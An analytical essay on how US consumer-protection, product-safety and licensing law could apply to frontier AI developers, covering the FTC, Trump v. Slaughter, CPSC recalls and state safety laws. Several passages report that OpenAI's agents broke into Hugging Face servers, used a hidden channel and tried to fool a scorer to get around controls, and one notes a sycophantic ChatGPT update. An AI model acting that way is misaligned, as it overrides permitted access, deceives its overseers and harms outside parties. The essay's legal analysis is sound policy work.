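The privacy group EPIC wants the FTC to rescind the statement. EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) argues that only Congress can override the states here, and has declined to. EPIC also uses the deception test against the statement, arguing that reasonable consumers expect companies to obey the law, including state law, and do not expect an algorithm to discriminate against them. It thinks biased algorithms are likely to be unfair under Section 5, and cites the Rite Aid case, in which the FTC alleged particular harm to "Black, Asian, Latino, and women consumers".

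*Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026), by those two groups and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, focuses mainly on free speech. The groups argue that a language model has no accurate original state from which a developer could depart. A newly trained model only continues text. To make it answer questions usefully, a developer has to train it further on people's judgments about which answers are better, and those judgments involve values. The groups compare the proposal to an agency ordering newspapers to print a disclaimer whenever their editors put an undisclosed ideology before accuracy. They also warn that a later commission could use the same power against a model's answers on climate science or vaccine safety.

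ICLE, the law and economics centre, likes the idea of a single national policy on AI but thinks the statement needs substantial revision. It doubts that companies that warn users about errors have promised the accuracy the FTC describes, and it knows of no state AI law that makes obeying the FTC Act impossible. ICLE and EPIC disagree about how much regulation AI needs, which makes their agreement on pre-emption more persuasive.

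The free-speech objection is strong for contested political questions and weaker for practical tasks. If a navigation app secretly sent drivers past a sponsor's shops, the FTC could call that deceptive without judging anyone's opinions. ICLE accepts that the agency can act against false advertising of AI products.

But ICLE also argues that the FTC cannot treat a chatbot's inaccurate answer as the injury in an unfairness case, because the Constitution presumptively protects even false speech outside categories such as fraud and defamation. If courts agreed, the FTC would have trouble acting against a company whose chatbot gave parents false advice about vaccines, unless the company had made misleading claims about the chatbot. The argument would matter much less for an agent that breaks into a server, because a break-in is conduct rather than speech.

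The Federal Register still listed the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as proposed at the end of August, a month after comments closed, and the agency does not appear to have issued a final version since. Even a final version would not bind the courts. The law firm BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) describes a policy statement as normally the least binding form of guidance an agency can give.

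### *Trump v. Slaughter*

Slaughter and Bedoya sued over their dismissals. Bedoya then resigned from the FTC, so the court dismissed his claims as moot, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). Slaughter won in the trial court, and an appeals court refused to suspend the ruling, because the Supreme Court had unanimously upheld the same protection from removal for FTC commissioners in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935).

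On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Slaughter and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) sets out the reasoning. Chief Justice Roberts began with Article II of the Constitution, which gives "the executive power" to a single president. He reasoned that officials who use part of that power must answer to the president, so the president must be free to dismiss them. He found support in the First Congress's 1789 debates about the earliest government departments.

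In 1935 the Supreme Court had reasoned that the FTC worked more like a court or legislature than a government department. Roberts answered that the agency issues binding rules, decides cases in its own tribunal and sues in federal court, and that the Court's later decisions had treated each of these as an executive power. He wrote that Congress cannot force a president to keep officials "with whom he cannot work", as quoted in FEDmanager's *Supreme Court Narrows 90-Year-Old Limits on Presidential Removal Power*.

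Justice Sotomayor dissented, joined by Justices Kagan and Jackson. She pointed out that no provision of the Constitution specifically addresses removal, and that Congress had created independent commissions since 1887. She also asked why the majority treated the Federal Reserve differently. According to NOTUS's *Supreme Court Expands Trump’s Power Over Independent Agencies*, she warned that the decision turned the president's duty to carry out the laws into "a license to act in defiance of those very laws".

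FTC policy already changed with elections before this ruling. A new president could choose the chair at once, which is how Ferguson replaced Khan, and usually gained a majority as seats fell vacant. Now a president can also dismiss a commissioner over a single case. If the commissioners are about to sue a developer that the White House considers vital to national security, the president can tell them to drop the case and can replace anyone who refuses. He can also tell them to investigate a developer that has criticised him.

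The power to stop a well-founded case is more dangerous than the power to bring a badly founded one, because courts constrain it less. A president who wants to stop a case only needs the commissioners to do nothing, and a court will rarely make an agency sue. To win a badly founded case, the FTC would still have to satisfy § 45(n) and persuade a judge, though even an investigation that never reaches court can cost a company a great deal.

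A two-member commission from one party also has no minority commissioners to object publicly, so it is less likely to produce dissents like those in the Rytr case. Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, then in the minority, used those dissents to explain publicly what was wrong with the majority's theory, and the agency later adopted much of their reasoning.

Congress could restore some of these constraints. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members before an agency can act, or a supermajority vote that would need support from a member of the minority party. Either would make it harder to use the FTC for one party's purposes, but would also slow its response to a dangerous AI incident.

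### Ferguson's change of emphasis

In January 2025, days before he became chairman, Ferguson objected to an FTC staff report's discussion of how partnerships between large technology companies and AI developers might affect competition. Zweifel-Keegan reports that he called the discussion speculation and repeated his view from the Rytr case that government should give the industry "the space to realize its full potential".

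By 25 September 2026, two months after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack, he sounded very different. At a Reuters event he argued that companies are responsible for what their agents do, and that when a tool does what it is told, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" He still opposed new legislation for the time being, but said that if existing law proved inadequate, Congress should not listen only to the established AI companies about how to regulate them.

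Ferguson also said that "audit trails tell the real story", which Zweifel-Keegan reads as meaning that companies will in practice need tamper-proof logs of who authorised each task and what limits applied. Keeping such logs is sensible, but a chairman's remark at a conference does not bind a court or his successor. Zweifel-Keegan also expects the FTC to enforce the safety commitments that leading developers made at the White House that week. Deception law would allow this if a company broke a public promise that mattered to its customers.

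Ferguson did not have to abandon his position on Rytr to reach this point. The facts had changed at least as much as his theory, since OpenAI was running the agents itself and Hugging Face had suffered a real intrusion. The accuracy statement is harder to reconcile with his earlier caution, because it relies on inferring a broad promise from an industry's general marketing. Moriarty calls it a "fairly aggressive theory" for an administration that wanted less regulation.

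### Changes in theory and in the number of cases

| Subject | Under Khan | Under Ferguson |
|---|---|---|
| False claims about what an AI product can do | Sued DoNotPay and others | Continued, for example against Air AI |
| Supplying a tool that customers might misuse | Imposed an order on Rytr | Set the order aside |
| Biased results | Cited greater harm to some groups in the Rite Aid case | Proposed to treat undisclosed corrections for bias as deceptive |
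| A developer's own agents harming outsiders | No known case | Opened an investigation in 2026 |

These changes in what the FTC considers illegal do not show whether it became more or less active. There seems to be no published yearly count of its AI cases. Legal 500's *NAD’s AI-washing Cases Remind Advertisers To Qualify Performance Claims* (November 2026) referred to "several recent" FTC cases about exaggerated AI claims, so the FTC evidently kept bringing them. A count would also be a poor measure of its work on frontier AI, since one investigation of OpenAI could matter more than a dozen cases against sellers of business schemes.

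Ordinary enforcement continued. Mondaq's *FTC Updates (September 14–25, 2026)* (2026) reports that on one day in September 2026 the FTC announced a $225 million judgment against Amway over alleged false promises of earnings and a $100 million judgment against FleetCor, a payments company, and its chief executive. The agency had sued FleetCor in December 2019, during Trump's first term, and pursued the case throughout Biden's.

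### Unreliable safeguard or democratic control

One view is that these swings are how elections should work. Enforcing a law as broad as Section 5 involves choices about priorities, and voters can punish a president for bad choices more easily than they can punish a commissioner with a seven-year term. Independence did not guarantee good judgment either. The commissioners who proposed the ban on children's advertising had job protection, and Congress stopped them. The FTC moved towards investigating agents within months of the Hugging Face attack, which suggests that politically controlled officials can respond quickly to a new danger.

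The argument that presidential control makes the FTC accountable to voters is weaker when the White House uses the agency to avoid a vote in Congress. After the Senate rejected the moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, the executive order asked the FTC to find that existing federal law already overrode some of those laws. Voters choose a president on many issues at once, and few will have known about a policy statement on AI accuracy.

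Political control also tends to work best after a visible failure, but a safeguard against catastrophe has to work for years when nothing happens. In the earlier example of monitoring that cost $20 million a year, a sanction with a 10% chance of being imposed had to exceed $200 million. If the developer thinks the next administration is equally likely to keep that chance at 10% or cut it to 2%, the average chance is 6%, and the sanction would have to exceed about $333 million.

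The changes in policy have barely affected false advertising cases, which Democrats and Republicans both support. They have mostly affected newer legal theories about misuse, bias and agents, which are the kind the FTC would need to address most frontier risks. On those subjects Section 5 is an unreliable safeguard, even if each change was democratically legitimate.

A developer cannot safely rely on a lenient commission, though. The commission has until July 2029 to start a case to recover money for victims of the Hugging Face break-in. The next president takes office in January 2029 and could appoint commissioners who would bring the case.

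## Product safety regulators and recalls

Unlike Section 5 of the FTC Act, which depends on how a company treats people, product safety law depends on whether a product is dangerous. If a heater can set fire to a house, its maker has to report the danger and may have to recall the heater, even if its advertising was true. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) regulates most household goods in the United States, while cars and medical devices have their own regulators.

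### What the CPSC can do

The *Consumer Product Safety Act* (1972) gives the U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission its powers. The Commission can set a standard for how a product must perform or what warnings it must carry, if the standard is reasonably necessary to reduce an unreasonable risk of injury. If no feasible standard would protect the public, it can ban the product. Unlike the FTC, it does not have to prove that a harmful practice is widespread. But it must analyse a rule's costs and benefits, and it must rely on an industry's voluntary standard if that would adequately reduce the risk and companies are likely to follow it.

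Companies must also report hazards, even if nobody has been hurt. A manufacturer, distributor or retailer must inform the CPSC "immediately" once it has information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or poses an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. The agency's regulations interpret "immediately" as within 24 hours, though a company that is unsure whether it must report normally has up to ten working days to investigate first.

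The CPSC enforces this duty. Peloton sold a treadmill that could pull children and pets under its rear end, and by the time the company reported the problem, it knew of more than 150 incidents, including a child's death. In 2023 it agreed to pay $19 million, partly for reporting late. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *CPSC Compliance* reports at least five penalties above $15 million since 2023 for failing to report immediately.

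After a hearing, the CPSC can order a company to stop distributing a product, warn the public, and repair, replace or refund what it has sold. The agency can ask a court to halt sales during the hearing. Most companies agree to a recall without an order. Unlike the FTC in an unfairness case, the CPSC does not have to compare costs with benefits before it orders a recall.

The recall test also avoids two of the FTC's difficulties. A defect is a substantial hazard if it creates "a substantial risk of injury to the public" because of the number of defective products, the severity of the risk or some other reason. "The public" includes bystanders, such as a child who approaches someone else's treadmill. The injury also does not have to be "likely", so a grave danger might qualify at a lower probability, although a court would still have to decide how much risk is substantial.

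The CPSC can seek a fine for a first violation if the company knew, or a reasonable company would have known, that it was breaking the law. The CPSC's *Civil Penalties; Notice of Adjusted Maximum Amounts* (2021) set the maximum at $120,000 per violation and $17.15 million for a related series from January 2022. Each defective product can count as a separate violation, so a company reaches the series limit with 143 defective products. For OpenAI, $17.15 million is less than four hours of revenue at its third-quarter rate. A bill described by Senator Welch's office (2026) would remove the series limit and raise the maximum for one violation to $250,000. Executives who wilfully break the law already face up to five years in prison, which may worry them more than fines do.

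### Whether an AI model is a consumer product

The Act defines a consumer product as an "article", or a component of one, that companies make or distribute for consumers to use at home, at school, in recreation "or otherwise". An article usually means a physical object. CPSC's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning In Consumer Products* (2021), a staff report that the commissioners had not reviewed, concluded that no statute authorises the agency to regulate AI applications specifically, but it has authority over consumer products with AI built into them. That authority clearly covers a robot lawnmower, but it is less clear whether it covers a chatbot on a website.

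A chatbot is arguably a consumer product under the Consumer Product Safety Act. The forum post *AI-Relevant Regulation* notes that companies sell many AI systems to ordinary consumers. *Navigating the Definition of Consumer Product* (2019), on the law blog Retail & Consumer Products Law, reports that the CPSC's general counsel said in 1974 that any doubt should favour jurisdiction. But a court today would interpret the definition for itself, and it would probably hesitate to call a service on a remote server an "article". The case for covering a model that a developer uses only internally is weaker, because the Act excludes articles that companies do not customarily distribute to consumers.

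The agency has given some attention to software that makes a device dangerous. In a 2018 notice on connected products, it used the word "hazardization" for cases in which a product that was safe when sold becomes hazardous through a change to its code. It said in the same notice that it would not treat data security and privacy as product hazards. The 2021 staff report added that a product that learns or receives updates may behave differently by the time an investigator tries to reproduce an accident.

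The CPSC's current leadership reads its powers narrowly. In January 2026 three senators asked the agency to act on AI toys. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Klobuchar, Markey Raise Concerns on the Use of AI in Toys* describes testimony from parents whose children had died after conversations with chatbots. According to Retail & Consumer Products Law's *Maryland's AI Toy Safety Act* (2026), acting chairman Peter Feldman replied that the agency was neither equipped nor authorised to evaluate mental or emotional harm.

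Days later, Feldman told toy makers in a speech (*Acting Chairman Peter A. Feldman of the U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission*, 2026) that the CPSC is "not a content regulator". He also excluded physical harm from its remit unless a product's "physical characteristics or operation" proximately cause it. The CPSC can order a recall if a talking bear's battery burns a child. But if a child burns herself after the bear tells her that matches are fun to play with, the agency would probably regard the cause as content, even though the injury is just as physical. The parents could argue that talking is part of the bear's "operation". Feldman said that the agency had found no evidence of AI in toys injuring children, and reminded manufacturers to report any they knew of.

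This position rules out most frontier risks. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, damaged nobody's health. An epidemic started with a chatbot's help would kill people, which the Act clearly counts as injury, and it would not matter that the victims had never used the chatbot. But a criminal's decisions would come between the chatbot's answer and the deaths, so on Feldman's reading the harm would fall outside the CPSC's authority.

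The European Union's revised product liability directive, adopted in 2024, expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Victims need not have bought the product, and they can claim for medically recognised psychological harm as well as physical injury. The directive exempts free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. It gives victims a right to damages, whereas a recall is meant to prevent further injuries.

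### The agency's condition

A broader reading of the Act would also need an agency able to apply it. In May 2025 President Trump dismissed the CPSC's three Democratic commissioners, Richard Trumka Jr., Mary Boyle and Alexander Hoehn-Saric, leaving two Republicans, according to Morrison Foerster's *It Takes Three to Quorum*. One of them, Douglas Dziak, resigned that August, which left Feldman as the only commissioner. The Act permits removal only for neglect of duty or malfeasance, but that protection is unlikely to survive *Trump v. Slaughter*.

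The agency normally needs three members for a quorum, with temporary exceptions when seats are vacant. Before Dziak left, he and Feldman voted to delegate almost all the commission's authority to the chairman. No court had ruled on whether this was legal, according to Mondaq's 2026 guide *CPSC Notification Requirements, Recalls, and Recent Enforcement Actions*. A company facing an order from Feldman alone would therefore have had an additional ground for challenging it.

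The Senate confirmed two more commissioners, Karen Sessions and Brien Lorenze, by 51 votes to 47 in August 2026 (Product Law Perspective (2026)). The quorum returned on 8 September, when Lorenze took office. In November Trump nominated Feldman for another seven-year term. Crowell & Moring's *President Trump Nominates Peter Feldman To Serve As CPSC Chairman And Commissioner* (2026) takes the nomination as a sign that the agency's direction will continue.

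The White House has also tried to end the CPSC's independence. Its budget for the 2026 fiscal year proposed moving the agency's work into the Department of Health and Human Services, with $135 million and 459 staff, 75 fewer than the year before. Mondaq's *President's FY 2026 Budget Requests Would Eliminate CSB, Reorganize CPSC* explains that the move requires an act of Congress. The 2027 budget repeated the proposal. Consumer Federation of America's *Consumer Product Safety Commission* describes a letter to Congress in which 139 groups and other stakeholders opposed any dramatic restructuring, and the National Consumers League (2026) warned of a "regulatory black hole" if the transfer ended up in court.

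The CPSC's staff has already shrunk. Scripps News' *Consumer Reports sounds alarm over federal product safety watchdog* reports an estimate of 459 full-time employees in 2026, down from 546 in 2024, for about 15,000 categories of product. The agency says it is more effective than ever, and Feldman cites a record 542 recalls and safety warnings in 2025. Both sides may be right, since a smaller agency can still issue many warnings about familiar hazards. Writing standards for new hazards takes more specialists, and in 2025 the CPSC withdrew several unfinished rules, including one on table saws that it had begun in 2011. In 2021, when the agency was larger, its own staff warned that it had too few people who understood software and AI.

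### Tesla's recall by software update

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, has more experience with software. Its best-known software recall concerned Tesla's Autosteer, which keeps a car in its lane while the driver is supposed to stay alert and ready to take over.

In June 2021, NHTSA ordered carmakers to report crashes involving driver-assistance systems. Two months later, it opened an investigation into Tesla after 11 crashes in which Teslas using driver assistance had hit vehicles at emergency scenes. Its investigators eventually reviewed 956 crashes. They found that in 59 of these crashes the hazard was visible for at least five seconds before impact, long enough for an attentive driver to react. NHTSA concluded that Tesla's controls did too little to keep drivers attentive.

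Tesla did not accept this analysis but agreed in December 2023 to recall about two million vehicles, nearly all the cars it had sold in the United States. It sent the cars a software update, so owners did not have to visit a garage. The update made the warnings more prominent, added checks on the driver's attention, and suspended Autosteer for people who repeatedly ignored the warnings.

When NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, it reported at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse had apparently played a part. It immediately opened a new inquiry into whether the update was adequate. It had learned of 20 crashes involving updated cars, and it noted that owners had to switch on part of the remedy themselves and could switch it off again.

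NHTSA's Tesla case is encouraging for anyone who wants to hold AI developers responsible for foreseeable misuse. The agency did not accept that a warning to stay alert was enough, and its action protected people in other vehicles as well as Tesla's customers. But a criminal will look for ways around any safeguard an update adds to a model, whereas a careless driver looking at his phone may respond to a louder alert. The investigation also took 28 months to produce a recall and relied on hundreds of crashes. A regulator could not wait for that much harm to accumulate if the danger were an epidemic.

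### Approval before sale

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can require evidence before a product goes on sale. It treats software as a medical device if the maker intends it for purposes such as diagnosing or treating disease, even if it runs on an ordinary computer. Many low-risk devices need no review. Makers of most moderate-risk devices must show that their product is about as safe and effective as one already on sale. The riskiest devices generally need full approval, usually based on clinical trials.

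In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a program that examines photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes and gives a result without a specialist. The FDA considered a study of 900 patients at ten clinics, in which the program correctly identified 87.4% of those with more than mild damage and 89.5% of those without it. A regulator can judge the program by those figures because it does one task and doctors can check its answers.

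A frontier model has no single task, so a regulator applying the FDA's approach to medical devices would have to choose which dangerous abilities to test for and what failure rate to tolerate. A developer can also usually avoid the FDA's device rules by not marketing its model for medical use, even if millions of people ask the model about their symptoms.

The FDA's way of handling updates might be easier to copy. Since 2022, Congress has let the agency approve a plan for future changes along with the device, so the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. This partly solves the problem of consent orders that go out of date. However, a plan covers only changes the manufacturer can describe in advance, and AI developers cannot always predict what a new model will be able to do.

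### What recalling a frontier model would involve

The CPSC's recall powers, if Congress applied them to AI models, would work best on a model that runs on the developer's own servers. The developer could withdraw it, restore an earlier version or add a safeguard, and every user would get the change at once. In April 2025, OpenAI voluntarily reversed a ChatGPT update within days of its release because it had made the chatbot excessively flattering. Recalls of physical goods are much less complete. The CPSC estimated in 2017 that companies had corrected only about 6% of the recalled products that were already in consumers' hands.

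The regulator would still have to choose a remedy. When the CPSC judges whether a repair plan is adequate, the Act requires it to consider whether the repair changes what the product is meant to do. A filter that blocked every question about viruses would make a model safer but much less useful to a biology student.

These powers have a gap for models that a developer uses only internally. The Act lets the CPSC stop a company from distributing a product or making it for sale, but not from using its own product. A developer could fully comply with a recall order and still run the model in its own laboratory.

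Recalls become more disruptive when customers have built the model into their own products. If a hospital's appointment system depends on a model that the developer suddenly withdraws, patients may miss treatment. Replacing the model with a safer version avoids a shutdown, but the new version may handle the hospital's instructions differently, so someone has to test it first. A regulator could allow a few weeks for the change, but the hazard would remain during that time. The Act has useful provisions for such supply chains. If the CPSC asks, manufacturers must identify the retailers they supply directly, and the agency can make one company in the chain reimburse another for recall costs.

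A recall, like a deletion order, could not retrieve copies of published weights. But nobody could legally distribute a recalled model, so hosting sites would have to remove it even if they had no connection with the developer. That would keep the model from some casual users. For the copies that remain, the duty to report would be more useful than the recall. If the developer told a regulator within 24 hours that its model could find a particular flaw in hospital software, hospitals might fix the flaw before somebody exploited it.

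## Proposals to extend consumer law or replace it with a dedicated regulator

No federal regulator clearly has the power to recall an AI model, but some critics of the industry think enforcers should start with existing laws. On 13 September 2026 Lina Khan, the FTC's former chair, wrote on X that the government can already charge companies and their chief executives for releasing dangerous, unvetted or defective products. The Tribune's *Existing US laws can hold AI firms, CEOs liable for dangerous products* quotes her as saying that shipping flawed AI tools without adequate measures to stop rogue agents can be "unfair or deceptive".

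### Using existing law

In *Slippery slop*, an op-ed from about two weeks later, Khan writes that Congress "will need to legislate". She suggests mandatory testing, independent supervision and breaking up the largest AI companies. She criticizes executives for talking as if no laws applied to them while Congress decides what to do.

An unfairness case of the kind Khan describes would have to meet the three conditions in § 45(n), but she also made an argument about competition that might avoid them. Section 5 bans "unfair methods of competition" as well as unfair practices, and § 45(n) limits only the ban on unfair practices. According to *A Reminder From Lina Khan* (Wright, 2026), she relied on *FTC v. R. F. Keppel & Bro.*, a 1934 Supreme Court decision. Keppel sold penny sweets to children in packs with an element of chance, such as a coin hidden in a few of the wrappers. The Court upheld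 the FTC's order against Keppel because its competitors had to either lose sales or encourage children to gamble, which they felt "a powerful moral compulsion" not to do.

A developer that skips safety tests to release a model sooner puts pressure on rivals that run them. If the FTC treated this as an unfair method of competition, it could act over a risk to strangers without having to find an injured consumer. But courts later became stricter about such claims. In 1984 a federal appeals court threw out FTC orders against two makers of petrol additives, saying that the agency had to show something like an anticompetitive purpose or the lack of a legitimate business reason. Releasing a product early has an obvious business reason. The theory also depends on rivals who feel bound to run the tests, so it would fail in a market where every company skipped them.

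In an NPR interview published as WBOI's *Former federal regulator says existing laws already apply to AI* (2026), Khan doubted that the FTC, which she once led, would seriously investigate executives who have private lunches with the president. Her argument that existing laws cover AI may therefore be more useful to state attorneys general, who enforce similar laws and do not answer to the White House.

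### Enforcing the White House Accord as a promise

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models during training and deployment and ensure that the models do not hack other systems. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor should check this independently, and a board committee should oversee the other three layers.

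The Accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", and Khan called it "laughably toothless". Senator Richard Blumenthal objected that companies could simply stop being morally bound, according to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026).

Deception law might give the pact some force, as Zweifel-Keegan suggests, but the wording is an obstacle. A former official of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States points out in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that the companies only "believe" they "should" adopt the four layers. He says any government lawyer would strike those words from an agreement because nobody can prove them false.

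That is good drafting advice, but the FTC judges a statement by how a reasonable customer would understand it. The Accord also says of the controls and audits that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not the law requires it, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. Mark Zuckerberg said publicly the next day that every major American lab had "committed to implementing robust internal controls", and that this should give people more confidence. A customer who read either statement could reasonably take it as a promise.

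Proving a breach would be harder. The Accord sets no common testing method and provides for no government-appointed auditor, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. A company could meet its commitment by hiring a lenient auditor. The FTC would have a good case only against a company that did almost nothing, such as one that never hired an auditor. Even then, the FTC could not fine the company for a first violation, and the company could avoid future liability by publicly withdrawing from the Accord.

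### Amending the FTC Act

Congress could repair some defects of consumer law without creating a new agency. It could allow fines for a first violation by declaring that a frontier developer's breach of Section 5 counts as a breach of an FTC rule, as it did in December 2020 for deceptive claims about Covid-19 treatments. The same provision would let the FTC go straight to court for refunds under Section 19, without showing dishonesty. But a company owes a fine for breaking a rule only if it knew, or should have known, that its conduct was illegal, and a developer accused of a new kind of carelessness would argue that nobody could have known this.

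Congress could also restore the power to seek refunds that the FTC lost in *AMG Capital*. This would help people cheated by a company, but it would not make anyone pay for a disaster that had not yet happened.

Congress could bring nonprofit AI laboratories under the FTC by covering any organisation that trains a model with more than a stated amount of computing power. This would make more sense than removing the profit test from § 44, which would extend the FTC's authority to every church, university and food bank in order to reach a few laboratories.

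Congress could let the FTC write rules for frontier AI through ordinary notice and comment, as it did for children's online privacy. Explicitly instructing the agency to write safety rules would also largely answer the major questions objection. The agency would still need evidence to defend a rule in court, but it would not have to prove that a harmful practice was already widespread.

Congress would have to rewrite § 45(n) to protect third parties. It could replace "consumers" with "persons", and "likely to cause" injury with "creates an unreasonable risk of" injury. The new wording would clearly cover Hugging Face and the victims of an epidemic. If it applied to every industry, it would also let the FTC regulate chemical plants and dangerous driving, so Congress would have to limit it to AI developers. The amendment would then in effect be an AI safety law, and Congress would need a reason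 to have the FTC enforce it.

Senator Mark Warner's draft AI AGENT Act, the best-known bill on AI agents and consumers, aims to protect an agent's user but not third parties. A summary from the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) says the bill would give agents a "duty of loyalty to their user". CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* adds that he wants a federal registry of trusted agents. The duty of loyalty would stop a shopping agent from steering its user towards a sponsor. But an agent that broke into a shop's server to get its user a discount would arguably still meet that duty.

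### Safety duties in the states and the EU

Several US states have instead written laws specifically for frontier developers. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, and Illinois has SB 315. In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R) and Lori Trahan (D) released a 269-page draft in June 2026. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes its duties and fines.

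| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Obernolte–Trahan draft | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main developers covered | Over 10²⁶ computing operations in training and $500 million in annual revenue | Similar to California | The largest frontier developers | Models presumed to pose systemic risk, above 10²⁵ operations |
| Plans and tests | Publish a safety plan and follow it | Publish a safety plan | Publish a safety plan | Test the model, then assess and reduce its risks |
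| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Critical incidents, to federal regulators | Without undue delay |
| Outside checks | No audit required | No audit required | Audits twice a year | The European Commission can evaluate the model |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million a day | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
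| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Not law | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

Under deception law, a developer can reduce its exposure by promising less. California's law fixes this weakness by requiring large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and the state can fine a developer for a first failure to follow its plan. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. The law defines a catastrophic risk partly by scale, as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident, whether or not the victims are consumers.

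A company can still write an undemanding plan, and the $1 million fine is small, equal to about 13 minutes of OpenAI's revenue at its third-quarter rate. The federal draft's daily fine could reach $365 million over a year, slightly more than the revenue OpenAI would lose in the earlier example of a 30-day delay. The EU's maximum fine would be about $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in revenue.

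The Hugging Face break-in shows another gap. Most of the incidents that California requires developers to report involve death, bodily injury or a catastrophe that has occurred. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents might have met that definition, because they used a hidden channel and tried to fool a scorer. But a law meant to give early warning should clearly cover the most serious known escape.

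The European Commission has much stronger powers than the FTC. It can demand access to a model, including its source code, and can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The FTC has no clear right even to obtain a model for testing. However, companies' duties under EU law depend on their placing a model on the European market, so a research model that is only used internally may not be covered.

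### The AI Agent Accountability Act

A bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, directly addresses hacking by AI agents. Zweifel-Keegan reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate subcommittee in September that existing hacking law is poorly suited to agents because it requires intent.

MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes a bill that would make someone who knowingly runs an AI agent liable if the agent recklessly causes hacking damage. A developer would face civil and criminal liability if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack and failed to adopt reasonable safeguards. Federal and state attorneys general could also ask a court to stop the conduct.

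OpenAI could hardly have denied such knowledge in the Hugging Face case, because it was testing how well its models could hack. Hugging Face would count as a victim simply because it owned the computers. The parties would argue over whether OpenAI's isolation and monitoring were reasonable, and the FTC's order against LabMD failed because it relied on that same standard. A reasonableness standard is especially troubling in a criminal law, since an engineer could face prison over a standard that experts dispute.

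The bill would not cover a model that helps someone make a pathogen. It also would not require any tests before release, though companies might run more of them to avoid prosecution. Hawley says in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* that developers who knew they were liable would "pay a little bit more attention" to how they train their agents. That seems right for break-ins a company can survive, but the argument is much weaker when the damage would exceed everything the company owns.

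The senators announced the bill on 1 October 2026, and it had not passed by 9 November, when Dickinson Wright described it as a proposal. Unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### How a licence would work

Liability applies after something goes wrong, whereas licensing requires a developer to get permission first. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested licensing to a Senate subcommittee in May 2023. That September, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal published a framework under which an independent body would license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, on condition that they test models before release and report incidents. *Hawley, Blumenthal Unveil Bipartisan Bill Empowering Working Americans to Sue Big Tech*, published by Hawley's office, presents the framework as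 a way to protect consumers.

The two senators followed it in September 2025 with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers to submit their most advanced models to a testing programme at the Department of Energy. Developers that released a model without complying would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), the lawyer Andrew Tutt argued for an agency that would set standards for most algorithms and require approval before sale only for the most dangerous. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, considered requiring licences both to develop a frontier model and to release one. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have suggested that the government license private regulators. These regulators would compete for developers' business but would have to achieve safety results that the government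 sets.

These proposals leave many details open. A workable licence might go through five steps:

1. **Trigger.** A developer notifies the regulator before it trains a model with more than a stated amount of computing power, or as soon as a smaller model shows a listed ability, such as breaking into protected networks.
2. **Tests.** Evaluators whom the regulator has approved measure what the model can do and try to defeat its safeguards. The developer pays, but the regulator assigns the evaluator.
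3. **Decision.** Within 60 days, the regulator grants the licence, refuses it or attaches conditions, and gives written reasons that the developer can challenge in court.
4. **Supervision.** The developer reports incidents and seeks approval for any change that makes the model substantially more capable.
5. **Withdrawal.** The regulator can suspend the licence immediately in an emergency, but must hold a hearing soon afterwards.

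The main legal difference between a licensing law and Section 5 is that the developer, rather than the FTC, would have the burden of proof. In the earlier example of a model that might help start an epidemic, plausible estimates of the risk ranged from 1 in 625 to 1 in 160,000. Under Section 5, the FTC would have to prove that the risk was high enough to be unlawful, so this disagreement among experts would help the developer. If a licensing law allowed a risk of no more than 1 in 100,000, the developer would have to show that its model was within that limit, which the same disagreement would make harder.

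Reversing the burden of proof would require developers to show that they meet the risk limit. If the risk is too small to measure, no developer could honestly do so, and the regulator would have to refuse every application or accept evidence it knew to be weak. A more practical law would set requirements that people can check, such as a minimum success rate for safeguards against skilled attackers. Those requirements would be easier to enforce but would not guarantee that the overall risk was acceptable.

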